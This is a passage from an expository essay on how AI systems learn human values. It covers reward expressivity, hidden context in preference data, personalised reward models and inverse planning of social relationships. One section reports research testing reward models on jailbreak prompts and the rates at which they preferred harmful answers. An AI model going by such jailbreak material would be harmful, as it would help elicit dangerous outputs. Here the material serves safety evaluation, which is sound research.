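Moral philosophers have a similar debate about duties. Many people think that a woman shouldn't break a promise even to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. A theory on which everyone should minimise the number of broken promises implies that she should break hers. But we can rank outcomes separately for each person, a move philosophers call consequentializing. If one broken promise of her own ranks worse from her position than two broken by strangers, maximising gives the same verdict as the duty.

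Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory has a counterpart of this kind. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories have none. Suppose a woman has promised the same evening to her brother and to a friend, and under her moral theory she does wrong whichever promise she breaks. A theory that requires her to choose the best available outcome can't give that verdict, because at least one of her two options must be at least as good as the other and therefore permissible. The defender can give a lower utility to futures in which she doesn't apologise to the person she let down. That would predict her apology but wouldn't represent the claim that both options were wrong.

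Critics of consequentializing also object that it gets the explanation backwards. We rank the broken promise low because we already think it is wrong, so the ranking can't explain why it is wrong. This matters less for a machine that only has to act correctly in familiar cases, because a ranking copied from the duties leads to the same actions. It matters more when the machine encounters a new kind of promise, because acting correctly then requires knowing what the duty depends on.

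### The cost of a full table

Suppose a learner estimates the utility a woman assigns to ten options, such as carrying a sofa unpaid, carrying it for 20 dollars, or asking for a favour in return, in each of 20 relationships. If every combination of option and relationship can have any utility, the learner has to estimate 10 × 20 = 200 values. With enough data it may estimate all of them correctly, but when she meets a new colleague, it can't infer any of the ten values for that relationship from the other 200.

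A function based on Fiske's modes would need far fewer values. If each relationship used one mode, the learner could estimate 10 × 4 = 40 values and give each of the 20 relationships one of four labels. Once the learner had labeled her relationship with the new colleague, it could predict how she would rank all ten options in that relationship. Real relationships mix modes, and each mode needs local implementation rules, so the reduction would be smaller. But unlike with the full table, the learner could make these predictions before seeing how she treats this colleague, and then test them against what she does.

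The learner could also reduce how many numbers it must estimate without using modes, by placing each relationship on Cheng and colleagues' five scales, such as closeness and equality of power. It would then estimate a base value and five weights for each option, or 60 numbers in all, and could make predictions for the colleague from five ratings of that relationship. The need for a compact function is therefore a reason to represent relationships, but it doesn't show that they come in four kinds.

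Both compact versions are still utility functions, so the defender can use either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that any alternative to utility and reward functions should be compact too. A relational account with a separate rule for every relationship would be no better than the table.

### Rewards and memory

A reward function has a tighter limit than a utility function over histories. The usual kind is Markov, which means that each reward depends only on the present state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there are tasks that no such function expresses. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only its position, no reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. (A policy is a rule that says what to do in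 each state.)

Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state, in either order. Taking turns to pay for dinner has this structure. Suppose Ann and Ben have dinner twice and Ann should pay once. Let p₁ and p₂ be her rewards for paying at the first and second dinners, and n₁ and n₂ her rewards for not paying.

| Ann's plan | Total reward | Fair? |
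|---|---|---|
| Pay only at the first dinner | p₁ + n₂ | Yes |
| Pay only at the second dinner | n₁ + p₂ | Yes |
| Pay at both | p₁ + p₂ | No |
| Pay at neither | n₁ + n₂ | No |

The utilities of the two fair plans add up to p₁ + p₂ + n₁ + n₂, and so do those of the two unfair plans. Both fair plans therefore can't beat both unfair plans, whatever numbers we choose. This happens because the state at the second dinner doesn't include who paid for the first.

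Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples. Reward functions could express a smaller share of the tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A learner could face the same problem if it fitted one reward function to a woman's choices with friends and another to her choices with customers, and then had to combine them.

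Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions preferences must meet for rewards to represent them. They start with preferences over whole histories. If these obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward function exists, because the reward for each step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that change may require remembering the entire history.

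For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same event t comes before two possible histories, A and B. The axiom implies that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An earlier event can leave the difference between A and B as it was, shrink it or remove it, but it can't reverse it.

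Favours can break this axiom. Suppose a woman normally prefers charging a man for carrying his sofa (A) to carrying it for free (B) by 4 points, and he then drives her to the airport for nothing (t). After t, the axiom allows her to prefer charging him by 4, 2 or 0 points, but it doesn't allow her to prefer helping him for free. Under equality matching, she should prefer to help him for free because she owes him a favour.

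The defender can repair this by including the debt in the state. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the two-action example by using richer states. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points to reward machines as one way to write rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine keeps a small memory, updates it after relevant events, and uses it to set the next reward. Ann's could have three memory states: even, owes a dinner, and is owed a dinner. These would handle any number of dinners, whereas a table listing every possible history of who paid for 20 dinners would need more than a million rows.

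Some other goals are harder to capture with a richer utility function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Being there for a friend is partly modal, since a man may want his friend to be able to reach him at night even if she never calls.

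Norms can break the original four axioms if a learner treats the norms as limits on averages. Suppose a trader wants to earn as much as he can without making his friends lose money on average. Plan A earns him 10 dollars and costs them nothing. Plan B earns him 50 and costs them 10, so he prefers A. Plan C earns him nothing and gives them 20. If he tosses a coin between A and C, he earns 5 on average. If he tosses it between B and C, he earns 25 on average and his friends gain 5, so he prefers the gamble with B. Adding the same chance of C to both plans reverses his preference, which violates independence.

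Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a single reward can't always represent goals with constraints. The example is weaker evidence against the single-utility view than it seems, because few people would accept the trader's rule as a decent way to treat friends. They would expect him not to exploit friends in any deal, however generous he is in others. A large, fixed penalty for each exploitative deal would represent most of that norm without violating independence.

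### When a label makes a difference

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022) that utility theory treats very different values as the same kind of thing. It makes no fundamental distinction between a preference for a flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against eating pork. It also does not distinguish well between people who are vegan for their health, for ethical reasons or because of an allergy.

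A value learning researcher replied that a utility function can represent any difference in behaviour between the two cases, and that a "religious taboo" label adds nothing if the function already does so. The researcher also doubted that programmers could hand-design the right representation for each type of value. Miller agreed that a label is useful only if it affects how the system learns, generalises or decides, and said he had not meant programmers to write the types themselves.

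His original post lists six differences between types of value that could matter in this way: how open they are to trade-offs, how often people exaggerate them in public, how heritable they are, how they spread through a culture, how they change over a lifetime, and how well they predict a person's other values. For instance, a system that learns that a man is an Orthodox Jew can guess a good deal about what he eats but very little about which films he likes.

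The three vegans show when such information is useful. Suppose they have ordered the same meals for years, so one function fits all three equally well. A restaurant then starts serving meat grown from cells, without killing an animal. The ethical vegan may try it, the vegan with the allergy should not, and the one who worries about her health may want to see nutritional data. A learner that knew only their past orders would have to make the same prediction for all three.

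Miller also thinks a powerful enough algorithm might, in principle, discover all these types by itself from a huge record of human behaviour, but he asks how anyone would check that the result was accurate. If the algorithm did work, its success would confirm that the types are useful, whether or not anyone had named them beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to relationships. Both views can supply a utility function for the woman with the sofa, so the question is which description better predicts her next choice, and how much data and how many adjustable values each needs. Researchers could fit several functions of similar size to people's choices in 20 relationships and test them on a twenty-first. One function could use Fiske's modes, another the five graded scales, and a third only the payoffs and how long the two people have known each other. If the third predicted choices as well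 as the others, the relational view would be of little use to a value learner.

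## What a single reward learns from mixed relationships

A learner can fit a function that includes the relationship only if its data record it. A typical preference dataset records pairs of options and which one a person chose, but not whom she was dealing with. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for facts like this, which affect people's choices but aren't given to the learner as inputs. Hidden context can also include the annotator's identity, her instructions or the day of the week.

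### How the learner combines two rankings

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward function can take any values.

When the formula fits the data as well as it can, the number of wins it predicts for each option equals the number that option actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the options with the most actual wins must have the highest rewards. (The original proof includes a small penalty on large rewards. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats it without the penalty, which is the version used below.)

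Suppose an AI assistant learns how to settle restaurant bills from people's comparisons of four methods, one for each of Fiske's modes. Half the comparisons come from dinners with friends and half from dinners with business acquaintances, but the data don't show which.

| Way to pay | Rank among friends | Rank among business acquaintances | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person treats | 1st | 4th | 50% | 0 |
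| Equal split | 2nd | 2nd | 67% | +0.53 |
| Senior person pays | 3rd | 3rd | 33% | −0.53 |
| Each pays their own | 4th | 1st | 50% | 0 |

The equal split beats the senior person paying in every comparison and ties with each of the other two options, so it averages 2 wins in 3 comparisons. If the equal split has reward x, then by symmetry the senior person paying has reward −x and the other two options have reward 0. So x must satisfy 2σ(x) + σ(2x) = 2, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that an option beats another whose reward is lower by x. At x = 0.53, the left side is 2 × 0.63 + 0.74, which is 2.

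The assistant therefore picks the equal split, which is nobody's first choice. It also predicts only a 74% chance that a person will prefer the equal split to having the senior person pay, although everyone in the data always does. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

The equal split can win even when a majority prefers something else. If 60% of the comparisons came from friends, treating would beat every other option head to head, but its Borda count would be 60%, against 67% for the equal split. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this tendency to AI systems whose answers feel like "the safe average". It argues that the training formula can produce such answers even if nobody intended the system to be cautious.

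Borda count also rewards strategic answers. In the 60% case, the friends could falsely rank the senior person paying above the equal split. The equal split's count would then drop to 47%, and treating would win.

The assistant's choice also depends on which options the researchers include. Suppose they add two slightly worse versions of treating, such as treating but forgetting the tip, to the example with an even mix of friends and business acquaintances. Both groups rank these just below treating. Treating now wins an average of 3.5 of its 5 comparisons and the equal split wins 3, so the assistant switches to treating, although nobody has changed how they rank the original four options.

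Other voting rules are possible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry formula can make the reward match consistent majorities. In the 60% case, the assistant would then choose treating, which the business acquaintances rank last. Any single ranking will conflict with the preferences of at least one group.

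### Borda count and average utility

Suppose friends value treating now at 10 points instead of 3, perhaps because they take turns and look forward to it, while everyone's other values are still 3, 2, 1 or 0 according to rank. If half the data comes from each group, treating now has an average utility of 5 and the equal split has 2. But the friends still rank the four options in the same order, so no comparisons change and the fitted rewards stay the same.

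Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, mentioning them raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the learned reward is still higher for leaving them out.

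Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned order still matches average utility if the hidden context adds random noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. An annotator's lapses of attention might add noise like this, but a relationship doesn't, because friendship predictably raises the value of treating and lowers the value of paying separately.

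### When the compromise is right

The equal split is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the assistant has to settle a bill without knowing who is at the table. It puts the probability that they are friends at p, and it scores each option 3, 2, 1 or 0 according to its rank in their relationship. On average, treating is worth 3p points and paying separately 3(1 − p), while the equal split is worth 2 in either case. The equal split is best when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

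If the assistant could find out who they were, it would always get 3 points. At p = 1/2, asking first therefore adds 1 point, and the assistant should ask unless the question causes more trouble than that. At p = 0.9, treating already earns 2.7 points on average, so asking adds only 0.3.

With these scores, the Borda count is the average score divided by 3. A pooled reward therefore chooses as if the assistant knew only how common each relationship was in the training data. This is sensible for a table of strangers drawn from the same population, but it works poorly once the assistant has read "happy birthday to my oldest friend" in the booking, because the pooled reward still gives the equal split the same score. If 80% of the training data came from business dinners, the assistant would make the friends pay separately, which is their last choice.

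### Detecting a hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem with distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. One version estimates a mean and a spread, and another estimates the probability of each of several fixed scores. In the restaurant example, treating and paying separately should get wide ranges, while the other two options should get narrow ones.

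They measure how much is hidden with r², the share of the variation in scores that the options explain. With the rank scores above, r² would be 0.1, so the relationship would account for the other 90%.

They tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions the annotators followed.

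The combined data also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When they instead used the fixed-score version and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious rule, the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, more than the ordinary reward did, so the improvement came from avoiding answers that people disagreed about.

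That caution is better suited to handling jailbreaks than to splitting a dinner bill. The range of scores for treating the others includes a low one, so a cautious assistant would favor an equal split even more strongly than before. A wide range would be more useful as a signal to ask who is at the dinner.

A wide range also doesn't show why people disagree. If treating and the equal split each win half their comparisons, the cause might be two relationships, two kinds of people, or people who had no preference but had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous two-way choices can't separate lasting disagreement from such forced answers, however good the statistical method. Letting people decline to choose would help detect forced answers, although the paper warns that declining doesn't always mean the options are incomparable. To find the relationships,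 the learner would also need to know which comparisons belong together.

### Inferring the context from earlier choices

Several newer methods do group the comparisons, usually by person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to turn a few of a person's choices into a short list of numbers called a latent variable. A second network predicts rewards from an option and those numbers, so the same option can get different rewards for two people, even though nobody has told the system how they differ.

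In Poddar and colleagues' main language experiment, one simulated user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. A single Bradley-Terry reward predicted 49.8% of the choices correctly, and their method predicted 74.8%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The single reward did so badly partly because they had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed. In simulated robot tasks, their system adapted with about half as many questions when it chose the most informative ones.

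But one person can have several kinds of relationships. Suppose a woman has dinner with friends on Fridays and business acquaintances on Mondays, and half her recorded choices come from each. A method that gives her one latent variable would pool her choices, like the pooled data in the table, and could recommend the equal split on both days. To avoid this, the learner would have to infer a separate latent variable for each relationship or occasion, from choices already grouped that way.

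The second network can also learn to ignore the latent variable, which leaves the system with a single reward. Kim and Kim (2026) found this in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where two types of user formed separate groups on a simple dataset about pets but merged on harder data. To check for the problem, they reversed all of a user's choices, so that the choices described someone with opposite tastes. In the failed systems, the latent variable hardly changed. They then trained the first network to put such opposites in mirrored positions, and report fewer failures and better predictions. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same fix.

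A related approach puts a user's earlier comparisons into a language model's prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on those comparisons, so that each rejected answer became the chosen one. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Yet including the comparisons did affect the models, raising training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had seen before. A restaurant assistant might similarly recognise friends from the fact that they had been asked about birthday dinners, without learning anything from how they chose to pay.

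Wang and colleagues' own method uses each comparison to adjust a small set of the model's weights to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. It was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best competing methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also adapts a reward from example comparisons, but it assumes that all the examples reflect the same criterion, which would not be true of a mix of examples from Fridays and Mondays.

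### Supplying the context

It may be easier to tell the learner what the situation is. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) tested this with data in which the context reverses the preferred answer. Existing models generally did better with the context but sometimes failed to use it, and further training on the reversals helped a great deal. Adding "They are old friends" to a prompt therefore helps only if the reward model has learned to use such information.

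Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue for the stronger assumption that context changes how important each feature of a situation is, while the underlying preference stays the same. For example, a robot that has always ignored a stove must keep away once the stove is hot, but its preference for safety over speed has not changed. In a 12-person study, participants were able to teach a robot their own contextual preferences in this way.

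The assumption works well for the restaurant. Suppose everyone likes both generosity and exact accounting, but friends give nearly all the weight to generosity and business acquaintances give it to accounting. Changing the weights then reverses the ranking. The assumption works less well for the neighbour who is insulted by 20 dollars if a feature's weight can fall to zero but never below, because a weight of zero would only make the money irrelevant. To predict the insult, the learner would need another feature for what the offer implies about the friendship.

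Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues also separate values from their weights in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method learns one reward for each value and then a set of weights for each agent. They tested it on simulated firefighting and route choice. Because each agent has a single set of weights, the weights would again have to vary within a person to represent her different relationships.

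Two other projects come closer to using social context. *Aligning VLM Assistants with Personalized Situated Cognition* (2025) gives a list of the user's roles, such as father at home and visitor at a museum, to an assistant that handles images and text. Its reward model learns to prefer answers that suit those roles over answers meant for someone else, such as a museum guide. *CRISP* (2026) trains reward models on cultural norms. These models were better at choosing appropriate responses to social situations than general reward models, including much larger ones.

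None of these experiments tested whether the contexts a system learns correspond to kinds of relationship. Poddar and colleagues' groups matched the simulated users because the researchers had built the users to differ in that way. For a more relevant experiment, researchers could collect the same people's choices with friends, bosses, flatmates and customers, hide the relationship labels, and test whether the latent variables recovered them. They could then check whether the groups resembled Fiske's modes or only separated formal dealings from informal ones.

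### Values and mistakes

Even a complete record of the relationship would not settle what people value. For example, a woman who always splits the bill equally with her friends may value equality, or she may want to treat them but worry about seeming to show off.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases and errors. The learner's only data are the actions. Any reward function can explain them, given a suitable planner, so predicting all of the woman's choices would not be enough to determine what she wanted.

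Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour doesn't solve this problem. One very simple explanation is that she wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she is rewarded for doing whatever she does, which makes her perfectly rational. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she hates everything she seems to want and is systematically bad at avoiding it. An assistant that accepted this opposite would try to give her what she least wants.

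These results depend on a measure of simplicity under which operations like reversing a reward are short to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the true explanation is more complex than the trivial ones, but the problem of opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from observed behaviour alone.

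Fiske's modes could supply some of these assumptions. A learner built on Fiske's assumption that people in equality matching want balance can reject the idea that friends who take turns paying secretly hate taking turns. It can also treat a missed turn as a likely mistake, especially if the person apologises, rather than a sign that her values have changed.

The modes would leave other questions open. A junior employee who always lets his boss choose the restaurant may respect her position or fear for his job, and both explanations fit authority ranking. The learner also has to identify the right mode first. If it assumes equality matching between two people who share freely, it may record a gift as a debt and remind someone to repay it. Human observers face this problem too. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), their inferences about how much a person wanted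 some food changed with the intimacy of the relationship.

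## Inferring relationships from behaviour

When two people take turns biting into the same burrito, an onlooker will usually guess that they are close. A learner could similarly treat the relationship as an unknown, as it already does with a person's wishes, and infer which relationship would explain people's behaviour.

A learner can infer relationships from behaviour by inverse planning, which infers the causes of an action by assuming that the person chose roughly the best option available. This requires a utility function in which the relationship affects people's choices. One approach describes a relationship by how much each person cares about the other's welfare.

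### Welfare weights

A simple formula for caring about someone else is

U = (1 − ω) × own payoff + ω × the other person's payoff

where ω is the weight on the other person. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026), a study of brain stimulation and generosity, uses this formula to predict how likely people are to choose the more generous of two options. With a weight of 0.2, another person's euro counts a quarter as much as one's own, because 0.2/0.8 is 0.25, an example that *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) also gives. A woman with this weight would keep 10 euros rather than let a colleague have 30, but she would give up the 10 euros if he could have 50.

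Psychologists call this ratio a welfare tradeoff ratio. They often measure it by offering a series of choices between money for you and 10 dollars for a friend, with your amount rising from 5 dollars to 10 and then 15. *Why Motive Matters* (2025) explains that researchers look for the point at which people start taking the money themselves. Someone who gives up 5 dollars so that the friend gets 10, but won't give up 10, has a ratio between 0.5 and 1.

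Measuring the ratio precisely takes many such questions. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) replaces them with a single slider that changes both people's payoffs. Each ratio has its own best position on the slider. This works only if each extra dollar for the friend costs more than the last, so that people stop when the next one would cost them more than it is worth to them. The ratio can also be negative, since people sometimes want to harm others.

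A learner that only watches people can't choose what to ask them, and a single choice is often ambiguous. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models an observer who infers people's motives from choices between two ways of dividing money. Suppose a man takes 8 dollars for himself and 8 for his flatmate when he could have had 10 and left his flatmate 2. He may care about his flatmate, or he may dislike unequal shares. If he later chooses 7 dollars for himself and 14 for his flatmate over 8 each, a dislike of inequality can't be his main motive.

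Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how people learn what weight to give others' utilities from a few observations and then apply those weights to everyone. In their account, each person's utility includes other people's utilities, which may in turn include those of others. Suppose a woman gives her brother's utility half the weight of her own payoff, and he gives his daughter's utility 0.8 of the weight of his. A benefit of 10 points to the girl is then worth 8 to him and 4 to her aunt, even if the aunt and niece have never met.

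Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attach the weights to abstract principles, rather than having the learner estimate a separate weight for every pair of people. The learner infers these by hierarchical Bayesian inference, updating its beliefs about individuals and about the general principles at the same time. If a man drives across town to help one cousin, a learner with a principle about relatives will expect him to help another cousin too. In the third part of their account, learners use these inferences to bring their own moral theory into line with the values of others and with their own attachments.

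A welfare weight can't represent the whole relationship, though. Suppose again that carrying the sofa costs the neighbour 5 dollars in effort and is worth 30 to the man who asks. She should help for free if 30ω is greater than 5(1 − ω), that is, if ω is above 1/7. Paying her would move 20 dollars from him to her, so she should prefer to work unpaid only if ω is above 1/2, which would mean that she values his dollar more than her own. But then she should also have given him the old lamp that she sold him for 20 dollars, so no single weight explains both choices.

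Colleagues and members of the same political party often care about each other's success while staying on formal terms. A learner that modelled only how much weight they give each other's welfare might wrongly predict intimate behaviour, such as sharing a fork.

### The relationship as a cost

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, by Alicia Chen, Ashley Thomas, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe, addresses how relationships can be inferred from behaviour. It treats a relationship as part of the surroundings in which people act. A formal relationship makes some actions uncomfortable, just as a wall makes some routes tiring.

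In one example, Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer she knew it was there and prefers Mexican food, because otherwise she would have had no reason to walk further. If Bob comes along and they eat from the same dishes, the observer can also infer they are probably a couple or close friends. Standard inverse planning would explain the sharing only by Alice's and Bob's tastes in food.

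Chen and colleagues treat the pair as one planner that chooses a joint action for both. The cost of an action is its physical effort plus the discomfort that it causes, and discomfort depends on intimacy, which runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much an action exposes two people to each other, for instance through physical contact or private information, regardless of their relationship. The exponent γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. At an intimacy of 0.5, half the discomfort remains if γ is 1, but only a quarter if γ is 2. The utility of an action is its reward minus both costs. The reward increases with how much the pair want the outcome and how fully the action achieves it.

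The learner then needs to know what else the pair could have done. Sharing one burrito is weak evidence of intimacy if the truck had only one left. Chen and colleagues used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, to propose alternatives for each story, usually two to four. In separate queries, the language model scored every action for effort, risk and how well it achieved the pair's goal. The researchers repeated the proposals 20 times for each version of a story, because the language model didn't always suggest the same alternatives. A probabilistic model then used the scores to calculate how likely each action was and infer the causes of what the pair did.

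### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two people have one burrito. They can bite from it directly, with a reward of 5, no effort and a risk of 6, or fetch a knife and cut it in half, with a reward of 5, an effort of 2 and a risk of 1. Their intimacy is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, and γ is 1. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(utility), as in Boltzmann rationality.

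| | Intimacy 0.2 | Intimacy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of sharing bites | 5 − 0 − 4.8 = 0.2 | 5 − 0 − 0.6 = 4.4 |
| Utility of fetching a knife | 5 − 2 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 5 − 2 − 0.1 = 2.9 |
| Chance of sharing bites | 12% | 82% |

If an observer sees them share bites, the probability that they are intimate rises from 0.5 to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.12), or about 0.87. If they fetch the knife, it falls to about 0.17.

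Now suppose the nearest knife is further away and fetching it takes an effort of 4. A formal pair would share bites half the time, and an intimate pair 97% of the time. Seeing them share bites now raises the probability of intimacy only to about 0.66, because the long walk is another good explanation.

The same calculation can also infer an unknown wish from a known relationship. Suppose people can also walk away, with a utility of 0, the effort of using the knife is 2 again, and the reward is either 5 or 1, with equal odds. If colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2 eat the burrito, by either method, the probability that they really wanted it (a reward of 5) rises from 50% to 85%. For friends with an intimacy of 0.9, it rises only to 61%, because they would often share food they hardly cared about. If they walk away instead, the probability falls to 10% for the colleagues and 3% for the friends.

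A learner that ignored the relationship would have to draw the same conclusion about both pairs, so it would overestimate how much the friends like burritos or underestimate how much the colleagues do.

### Six experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these patterns in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories about two people. In one, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game with enough cash for one hot dog. Depending on the version, they leave without it, cut it in half, or take turns biting it, and clean knives are either next to the stand or several minutes' walk away. Participants gave their judgements before and after reading what the pair did, and the researchers measured the change.

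In two experiments, participants were told the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food. In two others, they were told how much the pair wanted the food and answered questions about the relationship. The last two experiments repeated these designs with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a lip balm, sleeping under one blanket, comparing salaries or lending an unlocked phone. In four experiments, participants also guessed the physical situation, such as whether a knife was nearby.

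The results followed the pattern in the worked example. Sharing was stronger evidence of hunger when the relationship was formal, and refusing to share was stronger evidence against hunger when it was intimate. People inferred a closer relationship when the characters bit from the same food, but less so when the characters badly wanted the food or had no easy way to divide it.

The model's predictions correlated with participants' average changes in judgement at 0.991 when participants inferred wishes about food, 0.987 when they inferred relationships from food, and 0.988 for the stories without food. The noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given how much participants varied, was 0.996 or 0.997. The researchers left each story out when fitting the model that predicted it. When they applied the utility function's weights from the food experiments to the stories without food,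 the correlation was still 0.977, so the same trade-off between reward, effort and discomfort seems to apply to saliva, sleep and secrets.

Chen and colleagues also tested two reduced models. One, like standard inverse planning, left out discomfort. It predicted how eating affected people's guesses about hunger, but its predictions hardly changed with the relationship, and it couldn't infer a relationship. The other left out reward and effort, so it treated a shared bite as a direct sign of intimacy. It correctly predicted that sharing would make people infer intimacy, but not that hunger or a missing knife would weaken the inference.

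These comparisons look less decisive for individual answers. Chen and colleagues had planned to judge the models mainly by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model made the participants' individual answers, but later made the correlation of averages their main measure. In the largest experiment, which asked about hunger, a participant's answers were only about 8% more probable under the full model than under the one without discomfort. In two other experiments, the planned analysis found no reliable difference between these two models. The full model did better there only after the researchers saw where its predictions were off and added an adjustment that gives more weight to the most relevant alternatives.

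Both results can be true because averaging removes the differences between participants, which were large. The pair's actions and the relationship or wish described in the story together explained 21% to 48% of the variation in individual judgements. The experiments are good evidence that relationships shift people's inferences in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence for this exact formula, partly because the best estimate of γ ranged from 0.32 to 3.10 across the six experiments.

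### From intimacy to other modes

Intimacy is only one dimension of a relationship, and the model assumes that more of it either makes an action less uncomfortable or has no effect. This works for sharing a fork, but not for the neighbour who resents a 20-dollar payment, because payments become more awkward as people get closer.

A learner could handle this by adding a second penalty that grows with intimacy. Suppose the 20 dollars are worth 2 points to her, and taking money has a coldness of 4, which the learner multiplies by intimacy to get the penalty. At an intimacy of 0.2, being paid is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points more than working for free. At 0.9, it is worth 2 − 3.6, or 1.6 points less. If the learner starts with equal odds on these two levels of intimacy and sees her turn the money down, it should put the probability of a close relationship at about 78%. The experiments described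 here did not test this extension, but it uses the same reasoning as the burrito example.

The experiments also didn't test authority ranking, equality matching or market pricing. Chen and colleagues suggest that rank may affect the order and direction of an exchange, such as who goes first and whether people alternate, more than its content. Inverse planning could also use this kind of evidence. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that Ann and Ben take turns paying for dinner and that each pays whenever it suits them. If people who take turns switch payers 90% of the time and other people do so 50% of the time, three switches in a row raise the probability of turn-taking to 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.5³), or about 0.85.

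A learner that treats two people as one planner would misread some interactions between people of different rank. A junior employee may take a bite of her boss's dessert because she feels unable to refuse. The learner would infer intimacy from the shared food, although she was only deferring to her boss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out cases in which two people see the relationship differently or one of them acts reluctantly. To recognise these cases, the learner would have to model each person's beliefs separately.

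The stories, the participants and the instructions to the language model were all American. Chen and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ mainly in which actions count as risky, since in some places people share dishes or discuss salaries even with people they hardly know. If so, a learner could keep the formula and replace the risk scores. People from each culture would still need to check the new scores, because language models tend to reflect Western norms.

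A more basic limit for value learning is that the experiments measured what observers believed about fictional characters. Carissa and Josh have no real relationship or values, so the observers could not be right or wrong about them. A model that predicts observers' beliefs well has learned how Americans typically interpret such scenes, including any mistakes they share.

Even so, the model shows how the two views can fit together. Intimacy is one term in a utility function, and the pair choose by comparing total utilities, as in the single-utility view. But the term describes the relationship between two people, not what either of them wants, and the learner needs it to infer what they want. Comparing utilities can't replace representing the relationship, or vice versa, so a learner has reason to do both. The model doesn't settle whether relationships differ in kind or in degree, since it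 uses a single scale as a convenient way to study closeness.

### How well AI models recognise relationships

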